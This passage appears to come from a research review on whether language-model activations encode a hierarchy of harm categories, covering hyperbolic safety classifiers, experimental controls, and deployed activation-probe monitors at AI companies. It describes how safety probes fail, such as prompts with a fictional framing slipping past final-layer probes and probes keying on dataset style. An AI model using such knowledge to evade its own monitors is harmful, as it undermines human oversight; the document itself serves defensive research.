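Both sides are sums of coordinates multiplied by fixed weights, which is also what a linear classifier computes. At any single layer, a linear classifier given *x*₀ can therefore reproduce every such boundary. Since *x*₀ made no difference, separating Llama's activations apparently did not require one of these boundaries, although averaging over layers makes this argument approximate.

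To compare straight-line and hyperbolic distance, the researchers trained a prototype classifier once with each and changed nothing else. The classifier learns a linear projection of the activations and one point, called a prototype, for each of 14 categories. It then assigns each prompt to the category with the nearest prototype.

The classifier named the correct category no more often with curved distance than with flat distance, and sometimes less often. Strong curvature also made the harmful-or-harmless decision worse. But on the same activations, curvature improved retrieval, which ranks items by their distance from a query. The researchers found the same pattern for the subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, so the benefit is not specific to harm. The repository's README gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

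### How detection and retrieval can disagree

A detector needs one good boundary, and it doesn't matter how the points on either side are arranged. A ranking depends on many distances at once. Suppose a user asks about making a pistol, and three different projections put the question at these distances from four prototypes:

| | Projection A | Projection B | Projection C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
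| Explosives | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Phishing | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Identity theft | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Nearest category correct? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average precision for weapons | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Average precision finds the share of relevant results up to each relevant item's rank, then averages these shares. In projection B, firearms rank first and explosives last, so average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

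Projections A and B give the same label but different rankings. Projection C ranks both weapons categories first but gives the wrong one as the label, because it has pulled related categories close together. The same effect could hurt detection by placing a harmless question, such as how quarry workers time their blasts, among related harmful questions about bombs. This is one possible explanation for the split result, but the repository's experiments do not establish it.

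*HPS* describes the gain as better retrieval of the harm hierarchy, but its glossary defines the retrieval score by whether items from the same category rank near the top. That score could rise because each category became more compact, even if explosives were no closer to firearms than before. To test nesting, the score would need to give credit for retrieving items from sibling categories.

Other work also suggests that ordinary classifiers leave little room for improvement in detection. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. These scores show that flat-space methods work well. They do not establish the paper's conclusion that the two classes are linearly separable, because the probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear classifier for one activation of that model needs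 only 4,097.

Curvature also made no difference on a much harder task. In *Hyperbolic vision–language embeddings and loss functions for multimodal meme classification*, a classifier with hyperbolic prototypes scored an AUROC of 63.44%, compared with 63.4% for the flat baseline.

### The same split for paintings

Flo and Grossmann (2026), in *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks*, found a similar trade-off using 81,446 paintings in 27 styles, which art historians arrange in a tree. They took features from a frozen image model and trained a small network on them, with one prototype per style, in either flat or hyperbolic space. During training, a penalty pushed the distances between prototypes to match the distances in the tree.

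They also scored the original features, without any learned projection. These are the results for the flat and curved versions with the best classification accuracy:

| | Correct style | Sibling styles among the five nearest | Cousin styles among the five nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prototypes | 65.9% | 0.136 | 0.249 |
| Curved prototypes | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.296 |
| Original features, nearest neighbours | 63.5% | 0.160 | 0.277 |

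The last two columns are recall scores, so higher is better. The original features score between the two trained versions, so part of the curved version's lead comes from the flat version losing relationships that were already in the features.

The abstract reports an average gain of 8.7 percentage points for siblings, but this doesn't fit the paper's results for individual dimensions. The curved version leads by about five points at most, and the flat version is ahead in two dimensions, so the smaller figures are safer to rely on.

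The hyperbolic version retrieved siblings better, but it did not reproduce the reference tree better. Across the full range of dimensions, the two geometries did not differ reliably in how well their prototype distances correlated with that tree (*p* = 0.68), and average distortion was slightly lower in flat space. The hyperbolic version also kept its lead in sibling retrieval when the researchers trained both versions towards a star tree, so its advantage does not depend on teaching the model a nested tree.

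Curvature might not be the explanation. In two dimensions, all 27 curved prototypes ended up at almost the same distance from the centre, while the flat ones spread out widely. When points are equally far from the centre, the hyperbolic distance between them depends only on the angle between them, so it ranks neighbours in the same order as cosine similarity. A flat classifier that scaled every vector to the same length might do just as well, and would be a useful control for harm categories too.

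### What a learned projection can impose

Like the hyperbolic probes for reasoning, a hyperbolic classifier can create an arrangement that the original activations lack. The mean activations of 14 categories in 4,096 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so for any 14 points we choose, some linear map sends the means to those points. Such a map could put explosives next to phishing or place the categories in alphabetical order.

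Testing on held-out prompts would not expose the trick. A new question about explosives resembles the earlier ones, so the map would place it near the point chosen for explosives. Success on such a test shows only that the activations distinguish the categories, which is the first of the four claims about hierarchy.

If the prototype classifier in *HPS* learned only from category labels, any closeness between related categories probably came partly from the language model's activations. But the flat and curved versions used the same activations, so the difference between their scores can only come from the distance measure and its effect on training. To find out how the language model had already arranged the categories, a researcher should rank the original activations without a learned projection, as Flo and Grossmann did for paintings.

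The repository treats the shape of the activations as a separate question. According to its README, Gromov delta is unreliable in spaces with as many dimensions as a language model's. The README recommends measuring how much distances change when the points are embedded, and counting only the improvement over random vectors of the same dimension.

### HySAC: pushing unsafe content outwards

Researchers can also train the whole model to be hyperbolic. In *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (CVPR 2025), Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues did this with CLIP, an OpenAI model that places matching images and captions close together in one space. They trained their model, HySAC, on 165,000 sets of four items: a safe image, its caption, and an unsafe version of each.

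Training arranges the four items at increasing distances from the centre:

safe caption → safe image → unsafe caption → unsafe image

The model also has to place each item inside a cone that starts at the previous one and opens outward. The researchers call this an entailment hierarchy because they treat the unsafe item as a more specific case of the safe one. For example, a photo of a man holding a knife threateningly might count as a special case of a photo of a man in a kitchen.

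The unsafe examples cover 20 types of harm, including weapons, theft and hate, but the training objective includes no information about which types are related. Each set of four forms its own chain, and two chains about weapons need not share a branch, so the chains do not form a taxonomy of harm.

The main test uses an unsafe query to search a mixture of safe and unsafe items. The model succeeds if its first result is the query's safe counterpart. The table also includes ordinary searches from a safe caption to its image:

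| Model | Safe caption to its image | Unsafe caption to safe image | Unsafe image to safe caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 36.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Safe-CLIP, an earlier flat model | 45.9% | 8.0% | 19.1% |
| HySAC | 49.8% | 30.5% | 42.1% |
| HySAC without the safe-to-unsafe cones | 51.0% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Safe-CLIP trained in hyperbolic space | 46.9% | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| HySAC trained in flat space | 32.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

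HySAC's lead is large, but part of it may come from an extra step: before searching, it moves an unsafe query towards the centre, where the safe items are. Almost all of the improvement disappears without the safe-to-unsafe cones. Hyperbolic space alone made Safe-CLIP worse at both searches from unsafe queries.

The last row is weaker evidence for curvature than it looks, because the comparison is unfair. Poppi and colleagues trained the flat version with the hyperbolic model's settings and did not tune it separately. Despite training on this dataset, the flat version was worse than the original CLIP even at matching safe captions with images, so something in its training probably went wrong.

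The cones also had different widths. For a point *q*, their half-angles were:

- hyperbolic: arcsin(2*K* / (√*c* |*q*|))
- flat: arcsin(*K* / |*q*|)

In both formulas, *K* is 0.1 and *c* is the strength of the curvature. If *c* is 1 and the vectors have the same length, the flat cone is about half as wide as the hyperbolic one. Halving the width of HySAC's cones cut its success rates from 30.5% to 7.8% for unsafe captions and from 42.1% to 4.9% for unsafe images, so a fair test would tune the cone width separately in each space.

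HySAC can also detect unsafe images by checking whether they lie beyond a threshold distance from the centre. The paper reports 99.5% accuracy on 1,000 images of nudity and 78.9% on a mixed set of 442 safe and unsafe images. But the two results appear to use different thresholds. In the paper's comparison, a threshold of 0.52 gives 99.5% on the first set but only 59.7% on the second, while 0.53 gives 89.2% and 78.5%.

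An ordinary classifier built on CLIP did about as well, with accuracies of 97.3% and 76.9%. Its error rates on the mixed set suggest it was better. It wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe images and missed 11.0% of unsafe ones, compared with 16.5% and 6.8% for HySAC. With 237 safe and 205 unsafe images, those rates would give accuracies of about 95% for the ordinary classifier and 88% for HySAC, but neither figure matches the reported accuracy.

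### HyPE: treating harm as distance from the centre

*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia et al., ICLR 2026) presents HyPE, a detector for harmful text prompts built on HySAC. HyPE uses HySAC's text encoder unchanged and learns only one number, a radius. The radius is small but still contains most safe prompts, and HyPE flags any prompt outside it as an outlier.

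These are its F1 scores on three sets of matched safe and harmful prompts, along with the best score among the five other detectors in the study:

| Prompts | HyPE | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| ViSU | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| MMA | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.78 | 0.78 |

HyPE's lead is large only on new prompts from ViSU, the dataset that HySAC trained on. HyPE also recognised 99% of ordinary image captions as safe. On a set of only harmful prompts about sex and violence, it caught 66%, and the best alternative caught 65%.

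HySAC learned from pairs of safe and unsafe examples to move the unsafe ones outwards. Maljkovic and colleagues then fitted HyPE's radius using only safe prompts, but HyPE uses the distance that HySAC's training created, so the fitting does not show that the system discovered harm as an outlier by itself.

Reading it off does not require hyperbolic geometry. The curved distance from the centre to a vector *x* is

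*d* = arcsinh(√*c* |*x*|) / √*c*

The curved distance from the origin always increases with the vector's ordinary length, so limiting one is equivalent to limiting the other. Any benefit of curvature must therefore come from how HySAC was trained. This distance alone also can't be used to identify the type of harm, since phishing and explosives could lie equally far from the origin in different directions.

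The paper's only flat comparison applies the outlier method to the original CLIP encoder, with a reported F1 of 0.66 against 0.98 for HyPE. But the original encoder had not been trained to put unsafe prompts farther from the centre, so the comparison changes the training as well as the geometry. The reported F1 of 0.66 is also inconsistent with the reported precision of 0.08 and recall of 0.96, which would give an F1 of about 0.15. At that recall, an F1 of 0.66 would require a precision of about 0.50, as we would expect from a detector that flags nearly everything in a balanced test.

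### Do hyperbolic models use their curvature?

A model can have hyperbolic formulas and still behave almost as if its space were flat. Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, examined seven released versions of three image-and-text models: MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP. They measured how far the vectors extend relative to the curvature:

*u* = √*c* × length

stretch = *u* / arcsinh(*u*)

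A stretch of 1 means the space is effectively flat. The largest *u* for any image was 0.37, which gives a stretch only 2.2% above 1. The difference reaches 10% only when *u* is about 0.84. In two of the models, the median ratio between hyperbolic and straight-line distances was 0.998 to 0.999, so replacing one distance with the other would change very little.

The cones were often equally inactive. Their half-angle is arcsin(0.2 / *u*), which reaches its maximum of 90° when *u* falls to 0.2. Reducing the curvature widens all the cones, so a model can do this to meet the requirement that specific items lie inside the cones of general ones. Kim and colleagues traced six training runs and found that, while the curvature was falling, the cone requirement pushed it down at every step they measured. Without the requirement, the curvature still reached its lower limit, but after about 10,000 steps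 instead of 7,400.

The researchers also checked whether specific concepts lie farther out than the general ones that contain them. They used 100 pairs from an image benchmark, each made up of a specific class and its broader group. In the released models, true pairs followed the expected order no more often than shuffled pairs. The test could reliably detect only an excess of about 13.5 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a weaker effect. Distances between classes correlated with distances in WordNet, but the angles between vectors explained nearly all of this correlation.

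Models can learn radial order. In *HypRAG* (2026), a hyperbolic system for retrieving documents, distance from the centre rises by more than 20% from general to specific concepts, a pattern that flat embeddings lack. The paintings experiment also made real use of curvature, as its two-dimensional prototypes had a *u* of about 35, almost 100 times the largest value in the audit.

HySAC was not part of the audit, but it uses the same cone formula. Its curvature strength starts at 1, and training can change it to anything between 0.1 and 10. The boundary between safe and unsafe images lies at a length of about 0.53, which allows a rough calculation:

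| Curvature strength | *u* at the boundary | Stretch | Half-angle of the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.5% | 90° (fully open) |
| 1 | 0.53 | 4% | 22° |
| 10 | 1.68 | 30% | 7° |

The criticism would apply fully if HySAC's curvature fell to its lower limit, as it did in the audited models. If the curvature stayed near 1, the cones would be active, but the space would still be nearly flat.

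The lengths also fall within a narrow range. With a length threshold of 0.51, HySAC wrongly flags more than half of the safe images in the mixed set, and at 0.55 it misses 38% of the unsafe ones. Most images near the boundary therefore lie in a thin shell. As a circle's radius increases from 0.51 to 0.55, its circumference grows by 7.8% in flat space and by 8.6% in hyperbolic space with a curvature of −1, so the rapid growth that makes hyperbolic space suitable for trees has almost no effect over this range.

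HySAC may still have learned its order. When Poppi and colleagues plotted how far their training examples lay from the centre, safe captions, safe images, unsafe captions and unsafe images formed four separate peaks. This separation is also possible in nearly flat space. Even a fully open cone requires an unsafe caption to lie farther out than its safe image, in roughly the same direction.

The audit's criticism therefore applies more to the explanation for HySAC's success than to the success itself. Reporting HySAC's values of *u* and the share of its cones that are fully open would show how much curvature it uses. Comparing it with a flat version whose cones are tuned separately would show whether it needs curvature at all.

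## How well have the claims about harm trees been tested?

No published study of harm or refusal categories has thoroughly tested whether a tree explains its results better than the alternatives do. Categories could also seem grouped because they differ in several independent ways, because their prompts use similar words, or because the study used too few prompts. Each of these explanations needs its own control, and most studies have used only one or two.

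### Categories that cross

A star tree has no nested groups, so it is the simplest rival. A grid is harder to rule out, because its categories do form groups. Researchers call this factor structure: each category is a combination of independent attributes. Crimes committed for money, for example, can vary by target and by method:

| | Physical | Digital |
|---|---|---|
| Against a person | Street robbery | Hacking a bank account |
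| Against a company | Office burglary | Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays |

Suppose changing the target moves a category's mean activation by 1 unit, and changing the method moves it by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction. The four means then form a square with sides of 1 and diagonals of 1.41. The three sums in the four-point condition are:

- robbery–burglary plus account hacking–ransomware: 1 + 1 = 2
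- robbery–account hacking plus burglary–ransomware: 1 + 1 = 2
- robbery–ransomware plus burglary–account hacking: 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83

The two largest sums differ by 0.83, so delta is 0.41 and no tree fits. Hierarchical clustering would still produce a tree, but small measurement errors would determine whether it grouped the crimes by target or by method. The two groupings would match the activations equally well.

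A grid is harder to detect if one attribute moves the mean much more than the other. If changing the method moves the mean by 10 units instead of 1, the sums are 2, 20 and 20.1. Delta is only 0.05, while the estimated inner branch is 9 units long, so the grid looks like an almost perfect tree.

A better test is to measure the angle between the step from robbery to burglary and the step from account hacking to ransomware. The two steps are parallel in a grid, however small, but perpendicular in a tree that fits the squared distances.

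Some written taxonomies already use attributes that cut across each other. Kim and colleagues' DisaBench combines five areas of disability with 12 types of harm. The harm types form a shallow tree, but most, such as stereotyping, can occur in any area of disability. The eight categories in Yang and colleagues' *DangerLens* include cyber abuse, which is defined by its method, and identity-targeted abuse, which is defined by its target. A campaign to hack members of a religious minority would fit both.

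### Requests with several labels

A request with two labels is a problem for a tree because it belongs on two branches at once. If a model represents such a request by adding a component for each harm, the result is another square. Let *f* be the component for fraud and *p* the component for privacy violation, and suppose they are perpendicular and equally long. Relative to a harmless request, the positions are:

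- harmless: 0
- fraud only: *f*
- privacy violation only: *p*
- both: *f* + *p*

Requests with neither label, only the first, only the second, and both form the corners of a square, so no tree can match all the distances between them. Leaving out the requests with both labels would hide this problem, because any three distances that obey the triangle inequality fit a tree.

Requests that involve more than one kind of harm are easy to find. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a safety method on 628 BeaverTails prompts that each involved two to five kinds of harm. Their method estimates the risk of each harm from the model's activations and combines the corresponding safety directions, giving more weight to the larger risks. Overall, it produced safe responses more often than the other methods they tested. This suggests that treating harms as separate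 components is useful, but they did not measure whether the activations combine in this way.

Studies should therefore calculate category means from prompts with one label. They can then use prompts with two labels to test whether the components add up.

### What the text alone can produce

The six clusters that Bennion and colleagues found with ordinary sentence embeddings may partly reflect differences between the benchmarks that supplied the prompts. Many of the privacy prompts came from GretelAI, and many of the self-harm prompts came from WildGuardMix. The median prompt in each of these two benchmarks was over 700 characters long, compared with 55 to 136 characters in the other three. The prompts in the "privacy" cluster could therefore have been grouped partly by their length.

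The number of clusters was also uncertain. One method favoured five and another six, and the researchers chose six partly because an existing taxonomy had led them to expect more.

Even simpler methods can group categories. *PsychoSafe* (2026) clustered the names of risk categories with a sentence-embedding model, without any prompts. *HarmChip* (2026), a benchmark on computer hardware security, built dendrograms of threat categories from counts of words and word pairs in chatbots' responses. The broad groups were similar for the easy and hard versions of the benchmark. A dendrogram can therefore be repeatable even if it contains no information about a model's activations.

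Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, showed how much a prompt's wording can matter. Their probes for distinguishing malicious prompts from ordinary ones were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases also scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.

The researchers then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. After a language model reworded the prompts, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of them as harmless. The probes had apparently learned the style of the malicious datasets.

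These probes only separated malicious from harmless prompts, but the same problem could affect a tree of harm categories. If each category comes from a different dataset, the distances between categories partly reflect differences in style between the datasets.

### Matched twins and base models

The best way to control for wording is to pair every harmful prompt with a closely matched harmless one, as Park and colleagues do. A researcher can then build three trees: one from the harmful prompts, one from the harmless prompts, and one from the differences within each pair. If the harmful and harmless prompts produce the same tree, topic or style is enough to explain it.

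Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered its twin, so every difference could reflect refusal as well as harm. Keeping all the pairs and recording refusals separately would avoid this.

Tests that use matched harmless prompts also need to make the right comparison. Son and colleagues checked whether shared sentence templates could explain why knowledge-based and safety-based refusals looked alike. In Llama, the activations for the two kinds of refusal had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while those for their harmless counterparts had 0.94. The researchers concluded that templates did not explain the resemblance, but we would expect this higher similarity between the counterparts if templates did explain it. Subtracting each counterpart's activations, as the researchers did to compute their refusal directions, controls for templates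 better.

A researcher should also build the same tree from sentence embeddings and from word counts. The model's activations would support the claim of a harm tree only if they showed nesting that neither of these can reproduce.

Comparing a chat model with its base model, the version before safety training, can show whether safety training created the tree. Both models must get prompts in the same format, because a chat template could change the activations by itself. The comparison is imperfect because a base model's training text can include chatbot conversations and refusals.

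### Sampling error

Even with well-matched prompts, a different sample could give a different tree. The basic check, split-half reliability, is to divide the prompts in each category into two halves, build a tree from each half, and see which branches appear in both. The halves should come from different writers or datasets. Otherwise, the trees could match simply because the prompts share a style.

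Even when repeated samples of a category agree closely, errors that are negligible for the main split can matter for closely related categories. Joad and colleagues' directions for hate speech and help with crime are only about 0.08 apart, measured as 1 minus cosine. Directions from repeated samples of the same category are about 0.01 apart, so sampling error accounts for roughly an eighth of the distance between the two categories.

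Sampling error also makes a grid look more like a tree. If it adds 2 to every squared distance in the square of crimes, the squared sides grow from 1 to 3 and the squared diagonals from 2 to 4. Delta divided by the largest distance then falls from 0.29 to 0.13, because the errors push all the categories apart equally, as in a star.

Researchers can remove this bias by using both halves of the prompts to estimate each squared distance:

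*d*²(robbery, burglary) ≈ [*m*₁(robbery) − *m*₁(burglary)] · [*m*₂(robbery) − *m*₂(burglary)]

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are category means from the first and second halves. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average.

Choosing the best-scoring layer can also make a chance match look real. When Shah and colleagues compared their clusters with CatQA's categories, the best match, 0.072, was at layer 18, but layers 17 and 19 scored −0.045 and −0.056, slightly worse than random. A study that reported only layer 18 could have presented noise as a weak match. Researchers should use half of the prompts to choose the layer and the other half to test it. The choice also matters because some harms become detectable in much later layers than others, as Mohammad and Bayazıt found.

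### How the studies score

The table rates the main studies on how well they controlled for other shapes, the text of the prompts, and sampling error. Some of the studies were not designed to test for a tree, so a low score is not necessarily a fault.

| Study | Other shapes | Text | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | None | None: harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets | Partial: two models and all layers, but ten prompts per subcategory |
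| Park and colleagues | None | Partial: 100 matched pairs per category, but no text baseline or base model | Partial: three models, with steering repeated on new prompts |
| Maruyama and Pace | None | Partial: an untrained network and reworded prompts | Partial: 1,000 prompts per category, but one model and one layer |
| Kakkar and colleagues | None | Partial: all sentences come from models' reasoning | Partial: four models, but only four pairs of directions |
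| Joad and colleagues | Partial: two clustering methods | Partial: topic checks and rewritten prompts, but mixed datasets | Partial: repeated samples, but a full cosine table for only one model |
| Son and colleagues | Not possible with two categories | Good: 213 matched groups of prompts | Good: six models, all layers and shuffled labels |
| *HPS* | Partial: flat distances and random vectors | Partial: repeated on exam subjects | Partial: resampling, but one model |

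A search found no published study that meets most of these controls and has enough categories to test for a tree. Son and colleagues used the best controls but covered only two reasons for refusing. Joad and colleagues covered enough categories, but their prompts are less well matched. Among studies of harm types, Park and colleagues come closest to meeting both requirements, and they could test for a tree by comparing the category directions they have already computed.

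Son and colleagues' comparison with shuffled labels also shows why sampling matters so much. A probe for refusal in general had an AUROC about 0.45 higher than its shuffled version. For a probe for the difference between the two kinds of refusal, the gap was only about 0.11. A tree depends on differences between categories, so the evidence for one may be much weaker than the evidence that a model recognises harm at all.

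### An adequate experiment

An adequate experiment could use 24 narrow categories of harm. Eight would cover every combination of target (a person or a company), method (physical or digital) and aim (money or damage). These would be the four crimes in the square plus assault, arson against a business, deleting someone's files and sabotaging a company's servers. Including all eight would give the experiment a fair chance of detecting a grid.

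The other 16 should include categories that written taxonomies arrange differently. For example, CatQA puts self-harm and weapon making under physical harm, while Ma and colleagues have separate categories for self-harm and weapons. The researchers would compare the activations with both taxonomies and the MLCommons list. They would also need at least three narrow categories in some branches, such as explosives, firearms and poisons under weapons.

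Each category would have 200 pairs of a harmful prompt and its harmless twin, for 4,800 pairs in total. Four groups of writers would each produce 50 pairs per category, using the same mix of lengths and sentence forms. Each half of the data would contain 100 pairs per category from two of the groups. Annotators would assign every label that applied, and the researchers would set aside the prompts with several labels for a separate test.

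The researchers would test a base version, a chat version and an untrained network for each of three families of open models. At least one family should include a model much larger than the 7–9 billion parameters common in these studies. They would record each model's activations at the last token of the request, at every layer, then repeat the analysis at the position just before the reply.

The main statistic would compare how well different shapes predict new data. With squared distances, a researcher can describe a star, a tree or a grid as a list of splits. Each split divides the categories into two groups and adds a fixed length to the squared distance between any two categories it separates:

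- **Star:** every split separates one category from all the others.
- **Tree:** there are also splits around larger groups, and these groups never partly overlap.
- **Grid:** there are also splits that cross, such as person against company and physical against digital.

A star with 24 categories has 24 branch lengths to fit, while a fully branching tree has 45, so the tree will almost always fit the original 276 distances better, even if its extra branches fit only noise. Fitting each shape to half of the prompts and measuring its error on the other half would correct for this. Researchers should also try combining a tree with crossing attributes, since a model could use both.

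As a second check, researchers could adapt Victor and colleagues' tests for human judgments of similarity. These tests use only the rank order of the distances, so plain and squared distances give the same result.

The researchers would repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of layer, on several null comparisons:

- random categories, made by shuffling prompts among categories but keeping the writers and sentence forms balanced
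- random parents, made by keeping the 24 categories but shuffling which ones share a branch
- simulated stars and grids with the same amount of sampling error, to measure how often the method mistakes them for trees
- the harmless twins, sentence embeddings and word counts, to see how much of the tree comes from the text

### Does changing a parent affect all its children?

The last step is an intervention, since a model could have a tree in its activations without using it. Joad and colleagues' study contains a rough precedent. They removed a direction based on 32 harmful and 32 harmless WildGuardMix prompts from the activations of three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then counted how many refusals disappeared:

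| Model | Safety refusals removed | Refusals for inability or missing information removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96% | 25% |
| Qwen-7B | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65% | 53% |

In Gemma, the effect was much larger for safety refusals, including those from other datasets, as we would expect if they shared a parent. The difference was smaller in the other two models. The result also depended heavily on the prompts. A second direction, based on the same number of differently selected WildGuardMix prompts, removed only 2.5% of Gemma's safety refusals. Any test of a parent should therefore repeat the intervention with several samples of prompts.

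A more precise test would estimate a parent category, such as weapons, from some of its children and try it on another. Researchers would first subtract the component common to all harms. Otherwise, even a star, in which every category branches directly from general harm, could appear to have a weapons parent. They would then estimate the weapons component from what explosives and poisons still share, and remove it while the model reads requests about firearms, which were not used in the estimate.

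The expected result depends on how the model arranges the categories:

| Arrangement | Firearms requests | Phishing requests |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Little change | Little change |
| Tree with a weapons branch | Similar change to explosives and poisons | Little change |
| Grid in which explosives and poisons share "many victims" | Change mainly if there are many victims | Change mainly if there are many victims |

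The researchers would measure which broad category the model assigns to the request, whether it judges the request harmful, and whether it refuses. If only the assigned category changed, the model would be using the parent to classify the request but not to decide whether to answer. For comparison, they would remove random directions of the same size and components shared by randomly chosen categories.

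Researchers would also repeat the intervention on harmless requests about similar subjects, such as quarry blasting and target shooting. If the model became as unable to name the topic of these requests as it was for the harmful ones, the parent node would represent weapons and explosives as subjects, and the experiment would not have found a tree of harms.

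## What would a tree change for monitors and classifiers?

A tree of harm categories could help a monitor recognise rare harms from a few examples, but a search found no study that has measured this benefit. A tree would do little for a monitor that only has to block harmful requests. AI companies do monitor activations in stages, but the later stages use more compute rather than test for narrower categories of harm.

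Identifying the category of harm matters when different harms call for different responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the public form, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Vetted life scientists can use Mythos with some biology safeguards relaxed, and Anthropic planned similar access for security professionals. A monitor for such a system has to distinguish risky requests about biology from those about hacking.

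### From an activation to a category

A linear monitor has a weight vector *w* and an offset *b* for each category *c*. It gives an activation *x* one score per category:

score(*c*) = *w*(*c*) · *x* + *b*(*c*)

The monitor can convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and label the prompt with the most probable category. Or it can give each category its own threshold, so that a prompt can receive several labels or none.

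The weights can come from category means. A nearest-mean monitor picks the category whose mean *m*(*c*) is closest to the activation, which is the one with the highest value of

−|*x* − *m*(*c*)|² = 2*m*(*c*) · *x* − |*m*(*c*)|² − |*x*|²

The last term is the same for every category, so this is also a linear monitor, with weights 2*m*(*c*) and offset −|*m*(*c*)|². Training on labels produces a monitor of the same form, but with the weights that best separate the training prompts. Those weights need not reflect the arrangement of the means, which determines what a nearest-mean monitor does.

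### Three designs

Suppose a company receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful and belong to CatQA's 55 subcategories. It could use one general detector for harm, 55 separate detectors, or a cascade that first asks whether a prompt is harmful, then which broad category it belongs to, then which narrow one. If all errors are independent, the results are:

| Design | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
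|---|---|---|
| General detector that catches 95% of harm, with 0.1% false alarms | 950 | 999 |
| 55 detectors, each with the same error rates | At least 950 | About 53,500 |
| Three levels, each passing 95% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones | 857 | 999 |

Together, the separate detectors flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁵, or about 5.4%, of harmless prompts, because each adds its own false alarms. Fewer than 2% of the flagged prompts would be harmful. To bring the total back to 0.1%, each detector could flag only about one harmless prompt in 55,000. The cascade instead misses too many harmful prompts. It catches a prompt only if every level passes it on, so it catches 0.95³, or 86%, of the harmful ones. To catch 95% overall, each level would have to pass on 98.3% of the harmful prompts it receives.

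Real detectors make overlapping errors. If all 55 gave false alarms on the same prompts, the total false-alarm rate would stay at 0.1%. The 55 probes that Shah and colleagues trained pointed in nearly the same direction, so many of their false alarms would probably coincide, but detectors that similar could hardly distinguish one harm from another. In the cascade, overlap raises the share of harmful prompts caught, because the levels miss the same ones. It also raises false alarms, because the levels pass on the same harmless prompts.

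A simpler design, which needs no tree, avoids much of this trade-off. A general detector decides which prompts to flag, and a second classifier names the category of each flagged prompt. A wrong category name then never causes a harmful prompt to go unflagged, and the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1%.

A tree can also save computation, since a monitor that follows one branch computes fewer scores. CatQA has 11 categories with five subcategories each, so the monitor would compute 1 + 11 + 5 = 17 scores instead of 55. The saving is trivial for linear probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Running 55 such probes would take less than 0.3% as many operations as running the separate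 classifier.

Most of the published evidence concerns the general detector. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) reports that one direction at a well-chosen layer separates safe from unsafe text in areas such as law, finance and cybersecurity, and in 16 languages besides English.

Liu, He and colleagues combine several layers instead in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They train a small probe at each layer, keep the accurate ones that respond differently to disguised prompts, and train a single detector on the activations from those layers. In Qwen3-4B, the early layers strongly detected harmful prompts with a fictional framing added at the start, but the final layers largely missed them. Combining layers can therefore catch prompts that some layers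 miss. The probes distinguish only harmful from harmless prompts, so the detector doesn't combine evidence across types of harm.

### What deployed monitors do

Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built a monitor for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in two stages:

1. A linear probe reads the model's activations as it processes the request and writes the answer. The monitor smooths the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token does not trigger it.
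2. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, a separate language model, trained as a classifier, scores the whole exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated. The system used 3.5% as much computation as the company's previous generation of classifiers. Including the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. But the training labels only distinguish harmful from harmless exchanges, and they cover a single domain.

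*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Google DeepMind for detecting cyberattacks. The system relies on the probe alone when the probe's score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and uses a language model's classification for scores in between. It used the language model in about 8% of cases and made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. These findings informed the probes that Google put into Gemini.

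*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses the phrase "hierarchical monitoring" for this kind of arrangement, but the levels differ in how much compute they use. The probe at the bottom and the language model at the top perform the same classification task.

Some systems check the topic before the harm, which is one way of going from broad to narrow. In Fable 5.1, a probe escalates traffic that it flags as related to cybersecurity to a language model, which considers the probe's verdict when deciding whether to block the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI document that describes a fast first classifier for whether content is related to biology. These are very shallow trees, and nothing in the descriptions suggests that the companies derived them from distances between activations.

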